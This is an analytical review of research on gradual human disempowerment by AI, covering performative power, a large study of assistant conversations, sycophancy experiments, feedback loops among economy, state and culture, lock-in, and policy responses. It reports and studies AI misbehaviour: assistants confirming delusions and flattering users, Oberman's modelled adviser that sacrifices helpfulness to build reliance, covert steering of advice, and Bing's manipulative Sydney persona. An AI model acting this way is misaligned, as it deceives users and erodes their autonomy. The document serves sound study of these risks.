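In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Ammann argues that commercial pressure will tend to make people's values simpler. For example, an assistant could better predict what someone wants for dinner by narrowing their taste until they always want a burger and fries. A commenter on the essay disagrees, arguing that most recommenders choose whatever is most likely to get a click now, without planning for how the user will change, and that clickbait may even make people less predictable. Training a system on long-term results rewards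 steering people more, though not always towards predictability.

#### Performative power

Performative power is the largest average change in user behaviour that an operator can cause by altering its algorithm:

P = sup_f (1/N) Σ_u E[dist(z_u, z_u(f))]

There are N users. z_u is what user u does now, z_u(f) is what the same user would do if the operator made change f, and dist is the distance between the two. E averages over chance, and sup_f picks the change with the largest result. (Strictly, sup means the smallest number that no result exceeds, in case there is no single largest one.)

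Suppose a platform has four users and can make only two changes to its algorithm. An analyst wants to know how much the platform can change the number of minutes these users spend on political videos each day.

| User | Now | Under change A | Under change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 14 | 40 |
| Ben | 20 | 24 | 20 |
| Cara | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Dev | 30 | 34 | 0 |
| Average time | 15 | 19 | 15 |
| Average distance from now | – | 4 | 15 |

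The platform's performative power is 15 minutes, because change B moves two users by 30 minutes each. Someone who looked only at average viewing time would think change B did nothing. An analyst can rarely test every possible change, but the measured effect of any one change gives a minimum for performative power.

*Performative Prediction* (2023) works through a larger case, a search engine's power over traffic to a rival's website. In an experiment, moving a site down from the top result reduced its clicks by up to 66 per cent. The calculation lowers this effect by a fifth to allow for sites in second place. It also assumes that 80 per cent of the rival's search traffic comes from this engine, and that the site ranks in the top two for 70 per cent of those visits. The search engine could therefore influence about 30 per cent of the rival's search traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66).

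In Hardt and colleagues' theoretical model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and personalising decisions increases it. Two firms with perfectly interchangeable services have none, because users lose nothing by switching. An assistant that has learned someone's habits over a year is much harder to replace, so competition between assistants may protect users less than it does in the model.

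#### Behaviour and values

People's behaviour can change without their values changing. Ana may watch 40 minutes of political videos because they are at the top of her screen, and wish she didn't. Ammann acknowledges that the measure captures more than value change, but expects value change to be a substantial part of what it captures.

Analysts can test this by reversing the change. If Ana returns to 10 minutes within a week, her values probably haven't changed. If she keeps watching, and also joins a party and buys political books, they probably have, since the platform doesn't control which books she buys. She may have learned something that matters to her, so the analyst would still need to ask whether the change in her values was legitimate.

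### What 1.5 million conversations contain

The best evidence on whether assistants affect people in these ways comes from transcripts. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, one Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest on a scale from none to severe.

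Under one definition, people are situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, if a resident asks an assistant about a plan to clear a forest, the assistant could disempower her by convincing her that the forest is scrubland, pressuring her into ranking jobs above wildlife, or writing an official comment for her that doesn't express her view. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see, judge or act for themselves.

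Transcripts rarely show what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They separately looked for signs that disempowerment had happened, such as users saying they regretted sending a message.

| Type | What counts as severe potential | Share with severe potential | Share with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
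| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the assistant | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

The last column also covers conversations with moderate potential, so dividing it by the previous column would not give the share of severe cases that ended badly. The rates are low, but at 100 million a day, 0.076 per cent would be 76,000 conversations. The rates also vary by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

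In the conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, the assistant rarely invented claims outright. More often it agreed with something the user already suspected, and the user built on that. Some users came to believe that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them.

#### How users rated them

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, for all three types. The share was well below average where there were signs that users had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own, but above average where they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. This pattern would make sense if people rate harmful conversations poorly when they notice the harm, but rate some of them highly when they don't.

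Training on such ratings could therefore reward the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested a model of the kind developers use in training, which scores replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They used 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 candidate replies did not much change the share that were disempowering.

In the rated sample, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Possible causes include newer models, changes in who leaves ratings, and changes in how willing people are to discuss their troubles.

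#### What transcripts miss

Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so someone who asks for one moral verdict a day for a year would look like 365 people who each asked once. People who regret a message may never return to say so, which probably makes the counts of actual harm too low. The estimates of potential harm could be too high, for example because a user who asks "was I wrong?" may also be asking friends.

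The model's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95 per cent of test cases. This is a weak standard, because a rater using a four-level scale could call every moderate case severe and still meet it. The finding of no distorted value judgements is also weak reassurance, because people whose values have changed without their noticing won't report it. Interviews with the same people over several months would reveal more.

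### Losing control to an adviser

An AI that can only give advice seems safe, because people can ignore it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, shows mathematically how this protection can wear away over a long relationship. In the model, a person follows the advice a fraction ε of the time and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. After each message, ε changes:

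next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

η is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Oberman gives the example of a driver who stops checking an assistant's directions because they are usually right, and a year later can't work out the route alone.

The adviser's reward is the person's approval, and people who rely on it approve more readily. In each round it can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less useful one that builds reliance. In one of Oberman's examples, a reliance-building message immediately lowers approval by 0.1 units. It also raises the person's reliance, ε, from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 units of approval to every later round, and each round counts 5 per cent less than the one before. The later gains add up to 0.097 units in a session of 15 rounds and 0.102 in a session of 16, so an adviser that maximises approval will build reliance in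 the 16-round session but never in the 15-round one. If the relationship never ends and reliance doesn't fade, under the same formulas the adviser builds reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows its advice about 47 per cent of the time.

Oberman measures a person's control by what they can guarantee whatever the adviser says. Suppose a person left alone would always choose a worthwhile task, worth 1, over an easy one, worth 0. If they follow the advice 47 per cent of the time, they can guarantee only 0.53, because the adviser might always recommend the easy task. The guarantee stays at 0.53 even if the adviser always recommends the worthwhile task and the person gets 1 every time. This describes the man with the good adviser fairly well, since his life is going well but now depends on the advice staying good.

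Earlier measures of power capture different things. POWER, from Turner and colleagues, averages how well an agent could do across many possible goals, so it depends on which goals the analyst considers likely, and it counts an agent that does well by luck as powerful. Empowerment, a measure from information theory, captures how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next, but not whether the agent can get what it wants. Heitzig and Potham devised measures of long-term human power for an AI to maximise, whereas Oberman studies how an AI that maximises something else erodes that power. Performative power measures how far an operator can move people, but not what those people can still secure for themselves, and it considers one change to the algorithm at a time instead of a gradual build-up of changes.

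Oberman's proof uses a deliberately simple model and assumes that reliance raises approval. People in the model never use advice to form a better plan of their own, which is much of what good advice is for. Their goals also stay the same, so the model shows how people can lose control without their values changing. An adviser that also gave them false beliefs could reduce their control further, since they couldn't use options they didn't know about.

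### Assistants that agree too readily

Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, could harden beliefs even in people who reason well. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) analyses an assistant that picks examples to fit what the user already believes. Suppose a user is trying to discover a rule about number sequences and thinks "even numbers rising by two" and "any rising numbers" are equally likely. Suppose one in ten rising sequences fits the narrower rule. If the user assumes the assistant's examples are random, each one multiplies the odds in favour of the narrower rule by ten. After three examples the odds are 1,000 to 1, although the assistant would have supplied the same examples under either rule.

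In the accompanying experiment, 105 people worked on a task of this kind with an ordinary GPT model. Their confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points over three rounds, a small effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Rathje and colleagues whose title states a broader finding, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*.

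The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, who ran an experiment with 1,500 participants in 30 decision settings. The AI's advice was sycophantic, yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Suppose one person plans to invest €20 of €100 and another €80. An assistant can tilt its advice towards each of them by telling the cautious one to invest €40 and the bold one €60, but if both follow it, the gap shrinks from €60 to €20. Conlon and Schwardmann think that people drew information from the advice and, on average, allowed for its sycophancy.

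These results are compatible. People can become more confident without becoming more extreme, and new information in an assistant's advice may outweigh the flattery. In the number task, the assistant's examples gave the user little that could correct a wrong guess. Sycophancy therefore seems most dangerous when the user supplies nearly all the evidence, as when someone describes a quarrel and asks who was right. It is much less certain that assistants generally harden beliefs.

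Assistants also influence their users in ways other than agreeing with them. According to *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), language models covertly steer advice towards the opinions they express. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that ChatGPT increasingly tried to steer conversations with follow-up suggestions, and that users increasingly took them up. A suggestion to plan a second week of meals is harmless, but Oberman's model describes the habit of accepting suggestions.

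Memory could make sycophancy worse, because an assistant that remembers a user's grievances can keep confirming them. It could also help, by letting the assistant point out that the user previously held the opposite view. There is little direct evidence on which happens more often. A good test would be to randomly switch memory on or off for several thousand users for six months, and compare how often users in each group change their minds when shown good evidence against their views.

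### Does any statement of values change them?

To align a system, developers need some statement of human values, such as written rules, ratings or a record of past choices. Some critics raise the deeper objection that using any such statement alters the values it describes, even if the assistant serves those values perfectly. Suppose a service recommends videos that exactly match a woman's interests. She has a mild interest in archery, sees excellent videos about it, joins a club and a year later cares about little else. The service would now serve her badly if it kept to her old interests, but if it follows her new ones, it is serving preferences that it helped to create.

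The objection is largely right about the facts, but those facts are not specific to AI. Friends, novels and laws also change people, and without such influences nobody would have values at all. Ammann's account therefore doesn't require a system to leave values unchanged. The archery enthusiast could have stopped watching at any time. If she knew that and is glad she continued, the change looks mostly legitimate.

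The reply under Ammann's essay suggests judging an AI's actions by the values a person would have developed without it. An assistant could then gain nothing by reshaping its user into someone easier to please. But nobody can observe what those values would have been, and the rule could block good changes that only the assistant would have prompted.

Another answer is that only people's views about means should change, and that a system could safely serve their deepest values because those would stay fixed. But most people can't clearly separate their deepest values from their views about means. The woman may have taken up archery to make friends and then come to love it for its own sake. A system that treated her first description of her deepest values as final could also make a mistake permanent.

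The objection is strongest on scale and authority. A friend's idea of what makes a good parent competes with the ideas of other friends, whereas a widely used assistant could give millions of people the same one. A family court that adopted the assistant would add official weight to that idea. Sharma and colleagues prefer assistants that help people discover their own values to assistants trained to embody a fixed set of good ones. That would reduce the influence of any single statement, but some users will still want a verdict, and developers would still have to decide when the assistant should give one.

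## Judging whether the pressures reinforce each other

A society can tolerate many separate problems, such as an overwhelmed court, a flattering assistant or a firm that no longer hires juniors, if it can still fix them. In the catastrophic version of the argument, losing influence in one area also makes people less able to resist losing it in others. For example, workers with less bargaining power have less money for political campaigns, so the next government has less reason to protect their bargaining power. The evidence on flooding, decisions, persuasion and values can't settle whether this happens, because nearly every study covered only one area.

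### Links between the economy, the state and culture

Kulveit and colleagues describe how each of their three domains influences the other two. The last column of the table adds an example of how a loss of human influence could spread.

| Link | Ordinary example | How a loss could spread |
|---|---|---|
| Economy to state | Firms lobby and donate to campaigns | AI companies grow richer and spend more to keep rules weak |
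| Economy to culture | Companies advertise and buy media outlets | Platform owners make it seem normal to replace people |
| State to economy | Governments decide which contracts courts enforce | A government that lives on AI profits drops limits on automation |
| State to culture | Governments set school curricula and fund the arts | Officials use AI to shape what citizens see |
| Culture to state | Public opinion affects elections | Voters stop expecting a human official to hear them |
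| Culture to economy | Stigma makes it hard for an industry to hire | Stigma against replacing people fades, and boycotts end |

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these links, which people usually count on for protection, carry harmful influence as readily as helpful influence. Governments regulate markets and voters replace governments, but the tobacco industry also spent decades using its money to shape both government policy and attitudes to smoking. Using one domain to repair another can also move the problem instead of solving it. If a government protects people from manipulative AI content by deciding what they may see, its officials gain power over public opinion. Giving voters more direct control of the state leaves it more exposed to whatever is changing their minds. And since similar incentives act on all three domains, there may be no healthy one left to repair the others.

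The tobacco example supports both sides. The industry delayed regulation for decades, but many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned their advertising, and smoking lost much of its prestige. The same links can spread repairs as well as damage, so their existence shows that a spiral is possible but not that it is likely.

### The case for culture as the starting point

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that the spiral starts in culture. (A meme here is an idea or habit that spreads by imitation.) People notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop counting. But culture shapes what people want, so a harmful cultural change may just feel like wanting something new.

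Memetic capture occurs when AI takes over so much of a community's culture that it no longer serves people and they can't tell. AI can write the songs and stories, choose which ones reach an audience, and replace the friends and teachers who help people work out their values. In Sahoo's account, distorted values lead to bad politics, which leads to bad economic regulation, which speeds up the adoption of AI and so distorts culture further.

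The point about noticing is plausible and fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. But it is hard to test, because a lack of complaints would count in its favour. The evidence for the rest of the chain is thin. Sahoo says that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but cites a 2014 book chapter, which was written before most of the alleged effects could have been measured.

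One of Sahoo's own case studies includes a successful repair. In early 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat drew out a volatile and manipulative persona called Sydney. Posts and news stories about it became part of the training data for later models, and models from other companies slipped easily into the same behaviour. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent this, and that the harm was small. AI and culture did form a feedback loop, but people noticed it within weeks and companies acted on it.

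### An example with two systems

A small calculation shows what the disagreement is about. Let x be people's loss of influence over the economy and y their loss of influence over the state, in the same arbitrary units. Both start at zero, and x′ and y′ are next year's values:

x′ = 0.7x + by + 1

y′ = bx + 0.7y

The 1 is the new pressure on the economy each year, for example from firms that replace people. The 0.7 means society repairs 30 per cent of each existing loss every year. The link, b, is the fraction of the loss in one system that adds to the loss in the other.

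| Loss of influence over the economy (x) | After 5 years | After 10 | After 20 | After 50 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link (b = 0) | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 | Settles at 3.3 |
| Weak link (b = 0.2) | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 6.0 | Settles at 6 |
| Strong link (b = 0.35) | 3.5 | 7.1 | 17.3 | 105 | Grows without limit |
| Strong link, but public reaction lowers 0.7 to 0.6 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 9.9 | Settles at 10.7 |

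People can't lose more influence than they have, so "without limit" means until they have none left. This happens when b is larger than the share that society repairs each year, which is 0.3 in the first three rows and 0.4 in the last. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. The dispute between those who expect a spiral and those who don't is largely about how big the real numbers are.

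The example also shows that a spiral needs links in both directions. If the economy affects the state with a strength of 0.35 but the state affects the economy with a strength of only 0.2, the losses level off, because 0.35 × 0.2 is less than 0.3 × 0.3. An analyst who shows that AI companies buy political influence would therefore also need evidence that the resulting policies further reduce people's economic influence.

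Sahoo's argument about culture fits the example if y stands for culture instead of the state. If people find cultural losses harder to notice, they will repair them more slowly. Suppose they repair only 10 per cent of the cultural loss each year, but still 30 per cent of the economic loss. Any link stronger than about 0.17 then produces a spiral, so even the weak link in the table would be enough. Whether the losses spiral does not depend on where the pressure first enters, so culture could matter a great deal because it recovers most slowly, even if the pressure began elsewhere.

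After five years, x is similar in all four cases. The loss in the other system, y, is more informative because that system is under no direct pressure. It is 0 with no link, 1.1 with the weak link and 2.0 with the strong one. A real study could compare, over time, regions where a large employer has automated most of its work with similar regions where none has. If turnout, local donations and the enforcement of labour law fell afterwards only in the automated regions, that would be evidence of a link from economy to state.

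### A model that puts a date on irreversibility

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) estimates how long people have before they can no longer recover. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. Policy myopia is the habit of dealing with visible crises while neglecting less visible dangers.

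Sahoo expects AI systems that compete for attention to make this habit worse. Governments spend their money on emergencies, and the analysts who might have prevented the next one leave or move to crisis work. Officials then delegate more decisions to AI systems, which keep applying the values they started with. In the model, people pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. With ordinary safeguards, such as a register for contesting AI decisions, they still pass it, but after 25 to 35 years.

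The main equation concerns C, people's capacity to contest and change what AI recommends:

next C = C × (1 − δD − α)

D is the share of decisions made without human deliberation, and a second equation makes D rise as C falls. Sahoo sets δ, the yearly loss from delegation, at 8 per cent and α, the yearly loss from disuse, at 9 per cent. α applies only when the capacity goes unused. If an agency delegates everything and never uses its own judgement, C falls by 17 per cent a year and reaches a tenth of its starting value in about 12 years.

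In this equation, C can at best stay constant, but real agencies hire people, train them and sometimes take work back. If the agency also rebuilt a tenth of its missing capacity each year, C would settle at about 37 per cent of its starting value and never fall to a tenth of that value. The conclusion that safeguards only delay the loss of capacity therefore depends on leaving recovery out.

Sahoo tries slower rates, which move the point of no return to 40–50 years, and faster rates, which move it to 8–12 years. The ending stays the same, which Sahoo treats as a sign of robustness. But every run uses the same equation, so changing the rates can't reveal a problem with it. Sahoo also reports that capacity recovers under a package of stronger reforms, but this equation could not produce that recovery.

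#### Where the 8 and 9 per cent come from

The sources don't support these rates. For the 8 per cent, Sahoo cites a 1989 book as having tracked the privatisation of the UK's prison service, but the country's first privately managed prison of modern times opened in April 1992, according to Bottomley and James's *From experiment to expansion*. Sahoo also cites Leggett's *Feeding the Beast* for the capability that organisations lose when people change roles, but that paper is about superintelligence and corporate capitalism.

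Sahoo supports the 9 per cent figure by citing *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* (Lewandowsky, Oberauer and Brown, 2009) as showing that complex skills decline by 10 to 20 per cent a month without practice. That article is about remembering words for a short time, and it argues against decay as the main cause of forgetting. The conversion to yearly rates is also wrong, because a skill that declined by 10 per cent a month would lose about 72 per cent in a year rather than 9.

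A check against the US federal budget has a similar problem. Sahoo puts spending on prevention in 2007 at $150 billion, or about 86 per cent of all federal spending. That would make the whole budget about $174 billion, but the government spent more than $2 trillion that year.

The model therefore gives no good reason to expect a point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or at any other date. The worry behind it is still reasonable, since offices can lose skills they don't use and emergencies can crowd out prevention. Analysts can use some of the indicators Sahoo proposes, such as how long prevention experts stay in their jobs and how often people challenge AI recommendations.

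### Conflict, mobilisation and reversal

In August 2026, Jedlička objected to scenarios in which every feedback makes things worse, and the policy myopia equation is a clear example. The objection is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider whether the three domains could restrain each other and whether people could revolt. They argue that AI would weaken both protections, but they say little about how people would organise or what happens when one group fights another over AI.

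Jedlička's most useful addition is that people react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A forecast of disempowerment could have the opposite effect, by alarming people enough that they prevent it. Jedlička calls a large enough reaction of this kind a "social singularity", a break in the course of society that could come before the technology people fear. Countries also have different institutions, so a reversal might succeed in one and fail in another.

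The opposition may still lose. Jedlička expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to organise in its defence, and notes that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power. The English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 had little lasting direct effect. Jedlička also accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

#### The 2026 midterms

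The November 2026 US elections provide some evidence of how strongly people react. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. PBS News (2026) reports in *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* that Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centres ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

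Campaigns had also begun to talk more about technology companies. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding these companies accountable, whereas Democrats and their allies had run only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. The group campaigns on this issue, so its count is more useful than its opinion that the message wins elections. Many of the advertisements were more about tax breaks or living costs than about AI.

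The industry tried to influence the result with money. Donors to Leading the Future, a network of political spending groups, include Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investor Marc Andreessen, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*. But *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. In this election, at least, the link from economy to state was weaker than the donors must have hoped. Elections are only one part of that link, though, and lobbying may work better when it attracts less public attention.

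Other evidence suggests that many people shared the reaction but few based their vote on it. Mills quotes Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, who said that AI came last among the issues behind people's votes, at 1 per cent. But when respondents were asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they named AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Politicians risk little by breaking a promise that voters like but rarely vote on. There was already public support for regulation before the election. Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* says that 46 per cent of voters viewed AI negatively and 26 per cent positively, and that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025. Yet the national framework that the White House published in March 2026 focused on overriding state rules.

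Opposing a data centre is also different from resisting a gradual loss of influence, because a data centre is a large building in a known place, and a company that can't build it in one county may build it in the next. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser who worked with several campaigns, heard a complaint closer to the disempowerment argument. Mills quotes him as saying that voters felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". If many people feel this way, the loss is less hidden from them than Sahoo's argument about culture suggests.

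#### Reacting in time

Those who expect a spiral can reply that mobilisation uses the influence people may be losing, so the midterms can't show what Americans could do without that influence. Kulveit and colleagues think a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it put pressure on anyone.

To include this reply in the two-system example, suppose the public can lower 0.7 to 0.6 only while x is below 15. With the strong link, x passes 15 in the nineteenth year. If people react in year 10, the loss settles at 10.7, but if they wait until year 20, they can no longer stop it. Jedlička could then be right about the early years and Kulveit and colleagues about the later ones. The backlash of 2026 came while measured job losses were still small, which is mildly encouraging because only an early reaction works in this example. But there is no evidence yet that the backlash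 can change how firms and governments use AI.

### What would make a loss permanent

A loss can be large without being permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of the future as locked in when its long-run outcome was uncertain before some point in time and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. Human extinction is one example. Lock-in can also be good, as when a society makes basic rights very hard to abolish. Change need not be impossible, so the definition also covers a society that could change its values but probably won't because it has thought about them so carefully.

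Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it feasible for an institution to pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, but they don't say how likely this is. The institution would have to store its values without errors, which it could do by keeping many digital copies in different places. It would need AI systems that reliably pursued those values, and a way to stop the systems from drifting, such as checking their decisions against fresh copies of the original. It would also have to be strong enough that no rival could interfere. They are more confident that an institution could preserve a record of its values and hold off rivals than that it could make its AI systems reliable and keep them from drifting.

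Past regimes ended when foreigners invaded, leaders died, new technologies favoured other values, or soldiers and officials rebelled. An institution that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies, and AI systems that don't age would spare it succession crises. If it were already dominant, its opponents would be unlikely to overtake it by using a new technology. Automated police and soldiers that shared its goals would not mutiny. Removing only one of these causes might make little difference. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis in which Anders Sandberg found that ending ageing would extend the average dictator's rule by only four years.

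This kind of lock-in fits poorly with fierce competition, because rival firms and states upset stable regimes from outside. Values in such a world would probably keep changing. But ordinary people might still be locked into having little say if every competitor that gave them more influence lost ground. This could happen without a dominant institution or a plan, but only if giving people influence remained a competitive disadvantage and every attempt to agree on a common rule failed.

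There may be no identifiable moment when a loss becomes permanent. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could first make itself stable for a few decades and then use that time to secure the next few centuries. Analysts therefore need signs they can check along the way. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that delegating decisions to AI doesn't by itself permanently disempower people. They may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only when people no longer have a realistic way to reverse it.

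| Question | Sign that people could reverse the loss | Sign that it may last |
|---|---|---|
| Can people overrule the AI? | They sometimes do, and their decision stands | They have the right but can't judge a case without the AI |
| Could anyone else do the work? | Trained staff or another supplier could take over within months | Nobody has done the work unaided for a generation |
| Who could block a return? | Opponents who can lose a vote or a court case | People who gain from the arrangement and control the courts and police |
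| How do people respond as the loss grows? | Opposition grows and policies change | Each protest or lawsuit achieves less than the last |
| What do competitors do? | They accept a common rule, or a return costs little | They quickly take business or territory from anyone who goes back |

An analyst should follow these signs over several years, because one reading can mislead. An agency could run for a week each year without its AI systems, record what goes wrong, and estimate how long a full return to human decisions would take. Suppose the estimate is three months in 2027, six months in 2028 and a year in 2029. This trend would be a warning even if the AI had made every decision well. If the estimate kept doubling, it would reach eight years by 2032, and a government elected for four years could not complete the return within its term.

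## Choosing a response

A response that works well at one pressure point may do nothing at another. A fee may reduce the number of weak court applications, but it won't stop an assistant from flattering its user. Sorting responses by what they change makes such mismatches easier to spot.

| What the response changes | Examples | Where it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy being optimised | Combining several measures; no longer publishing comment totals | Rankings, ratings and counts that people chase | People learn to raise the new measure too |
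| The reward for winning | Taxes; liability for false claims; rules that bind all competitors | Firms that replace people; campaigns that mislead | Rivals outside the rule gain ground |
| The cost of acting | Fees, quotas, identity checks | Flooding | Honest people with little money or time give up first |
| The institution's reliance on a weak signal | Asking for evidence instead of counting letters | Consultations; decisions swayed by length or polish | The institution finds no better signal, or people feel ignored |
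| The exposure of deliberation to competition | Citizens' panels; waiting periods before binding choices | Persuasion; changes in values; choices made in haste | The protected group makes its own mistakes, or nobody acts on its conclusions |

Some responses also stop working over time. Schmitz and colleagues point out that the puzzles websites use to block bots no longer reliably identify human visitors. And if an agency makes comments harder to send but still publishes the total, campaigns have the same reason to send them.

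### Structured deliberation and citizens' panels

Opinion-mapping platforms collect votes instead of letters. On Polis, which governments including Taiwan's and Finland's have used, participants see one short statement at a time and can agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements but can't reply to anyone. The software places people who voted alike near each other on a map, divides participants into two to five groups, and reports where the groups agree.

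A campaign gains little by submitting the same argument to Polis a thousand times, because a statement's support comes from other people's votes. But Polis gives new statements extra priority at first, so the copies will crowd out other statements unless a moderator removes them.

Fake participants are a bigger danger. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, a study of 119 Polis conversations, Gelauff (2026) explains that the platform normally recognises people by a browser cookie, so someone who clears it can vote again as a new person. The median conversation had 332 participants, so an agent that voted under 332 fresh cookies would match the real participants in number. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues therefore recommend credentials that let people prove they are real without revealing who they are.

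Organisers and software also shape the result. In conversations with many statements, the median participant voted on only 15 per cent of them. The software's formula strongly favours popular statements. After ten votes each, a statement that everybody supports gets 121 times the weight of one that everybody opposes, even if the formula rates the two as equally divisive. In 42 of 112 conversations, the number of opinion groups that Gelauff recalculated from the final votes differed from the number reported. A headline that the public "fell into two camps" may therefore depend heavily on the software.

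Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis on a large scale in 2025. According to *We Asked. You answered*, 7,890 residents voted 1,034,868 times in 33 days. These participants were self-selected and made up about 5 per cent of the county's population. Volunteer groups then combined the public's ideas with their own, and Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) lists nine resulting priorities. One includes "innovative approaches" to housing demand, which would be hard to trace to any particular vote.

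#### Drawing people by lot

Citizens' panels resist mass letter campaigns in a different way, because sending more letters doesn't improve supporters' chance of being invited. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes how organisers invite a random sample of the population, then hold a second lottery that balances the panel by age, gender and similar traits. The 30 to 200 members study the question and discuss it before making recommendations.

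A campaign can still gain influence over a citizens' panel if its supporters are more likely than other residents to accept an invitation. Suppose a tenth of residents support the campaign and invitations are sent at random. If 10 per cent of invited supporters accept, compared with 2 per cent of everyone else, supporters would make up about 36 per cent of the volunteers. Balancing the panel by age and gender might not correct this. Paying members and covering childcare would help, because more people without strong views would accept. If the panel meets online, organisers also have to check that each speaker is the person they invited.

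In 2024, Taiwan convened 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online rooms to discuss deepfake adverts that impersonated public figures. The citizens proposed making platforms liable for such adverts, among other measures. A law followed, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that impersonation adverts fell by 94 per cent within a year. The law probably caused most of the fall, and parliament might have passed something similar without the panel. But the panel quickly produced a usable proposal, and several parties supported the law.

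American projects mostly show how participants felt. The Napolitan Institute (2025) brought together more than 2,400 people to discuss freedom and equality. Civic Tech Guide's *What Do Freedom & Equality Mean to Americans Today?* reports that the share who felt heard by other Americans rose from 40 to 68 per cent, but none of them had to accept a decision they disliked. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, studied projects in California, Kentucky and Colorado and found that people were willing to accept the outcomes of deliberative bodies but had reservations about representativeness and accountability. Digital Watch's *California expands digital democracy platform for AI policy debate* describes the state's 2026 consultation on AI, in which an open online phase is followed by live forums for a smaller representative group.

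AI can help a panel find common ground. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes a 2023 British experiment in which a system called the Habermas Machine drafted four statements for each small group. Members ranked the statements and criticised the winner. These rankings are a proxy for common ground, so a system optimised for the highest ranking may learn to write something vague enough for everyone to accept.

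Officials can also ignore a panel. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues would require regulators to adopt its recommendations or publicly explain why not.

### Taxing AI use

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on the small units of text that a model processes. At a rate of 10 per cent, the provider would owe the government €0.10 for every €1 a customer paid for tokens. The main aim is to replace revenue that governments would lose if AI reduced people's earnings. The tax would be due where the customer is, so countries without AI companies of their own could collect it too.

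The tax would do little to slow the replacement of workers. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, so an insurer that used AI in place of its claims staff would pay nothing. Even if the tax covered firms, a 10 per cent rate would rarely change their decision to replace workers. If AI did a €40,000 job for €4,000, the tax would raise the cost to only €4,400.

A surcharge on tokens might also raise too little to replace the lost labour taxes. In the earlier example, a fall in labour's share of income from 60 to 20 per cent reduced the maximum revenue from labour taxes by 28 per cent of GDP. If consumers spent a fifth of GDP on tokens, a 10 per cent surcharge would raise only 2 per cent of GDP. A much higher rate would help, but the government would then depend on AI for its income, which is what worries Kulveit and colleagues.

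AI companies could not avoid the tax by moving data centres abroad, but they could still move their headquarters and research. Irwin and colleagues accept evidence that innovative firms favour places with lower taxes. Customers could avoid the tax by running freely available models on their own computers, where no provider bills them. The proposed remedy is an international register of advanced chips, which would take years to negotiate. A small country acting alone might also face retaliation, as when the United States threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. Irwin and colleagues therefore suggest that a group of countries act together.

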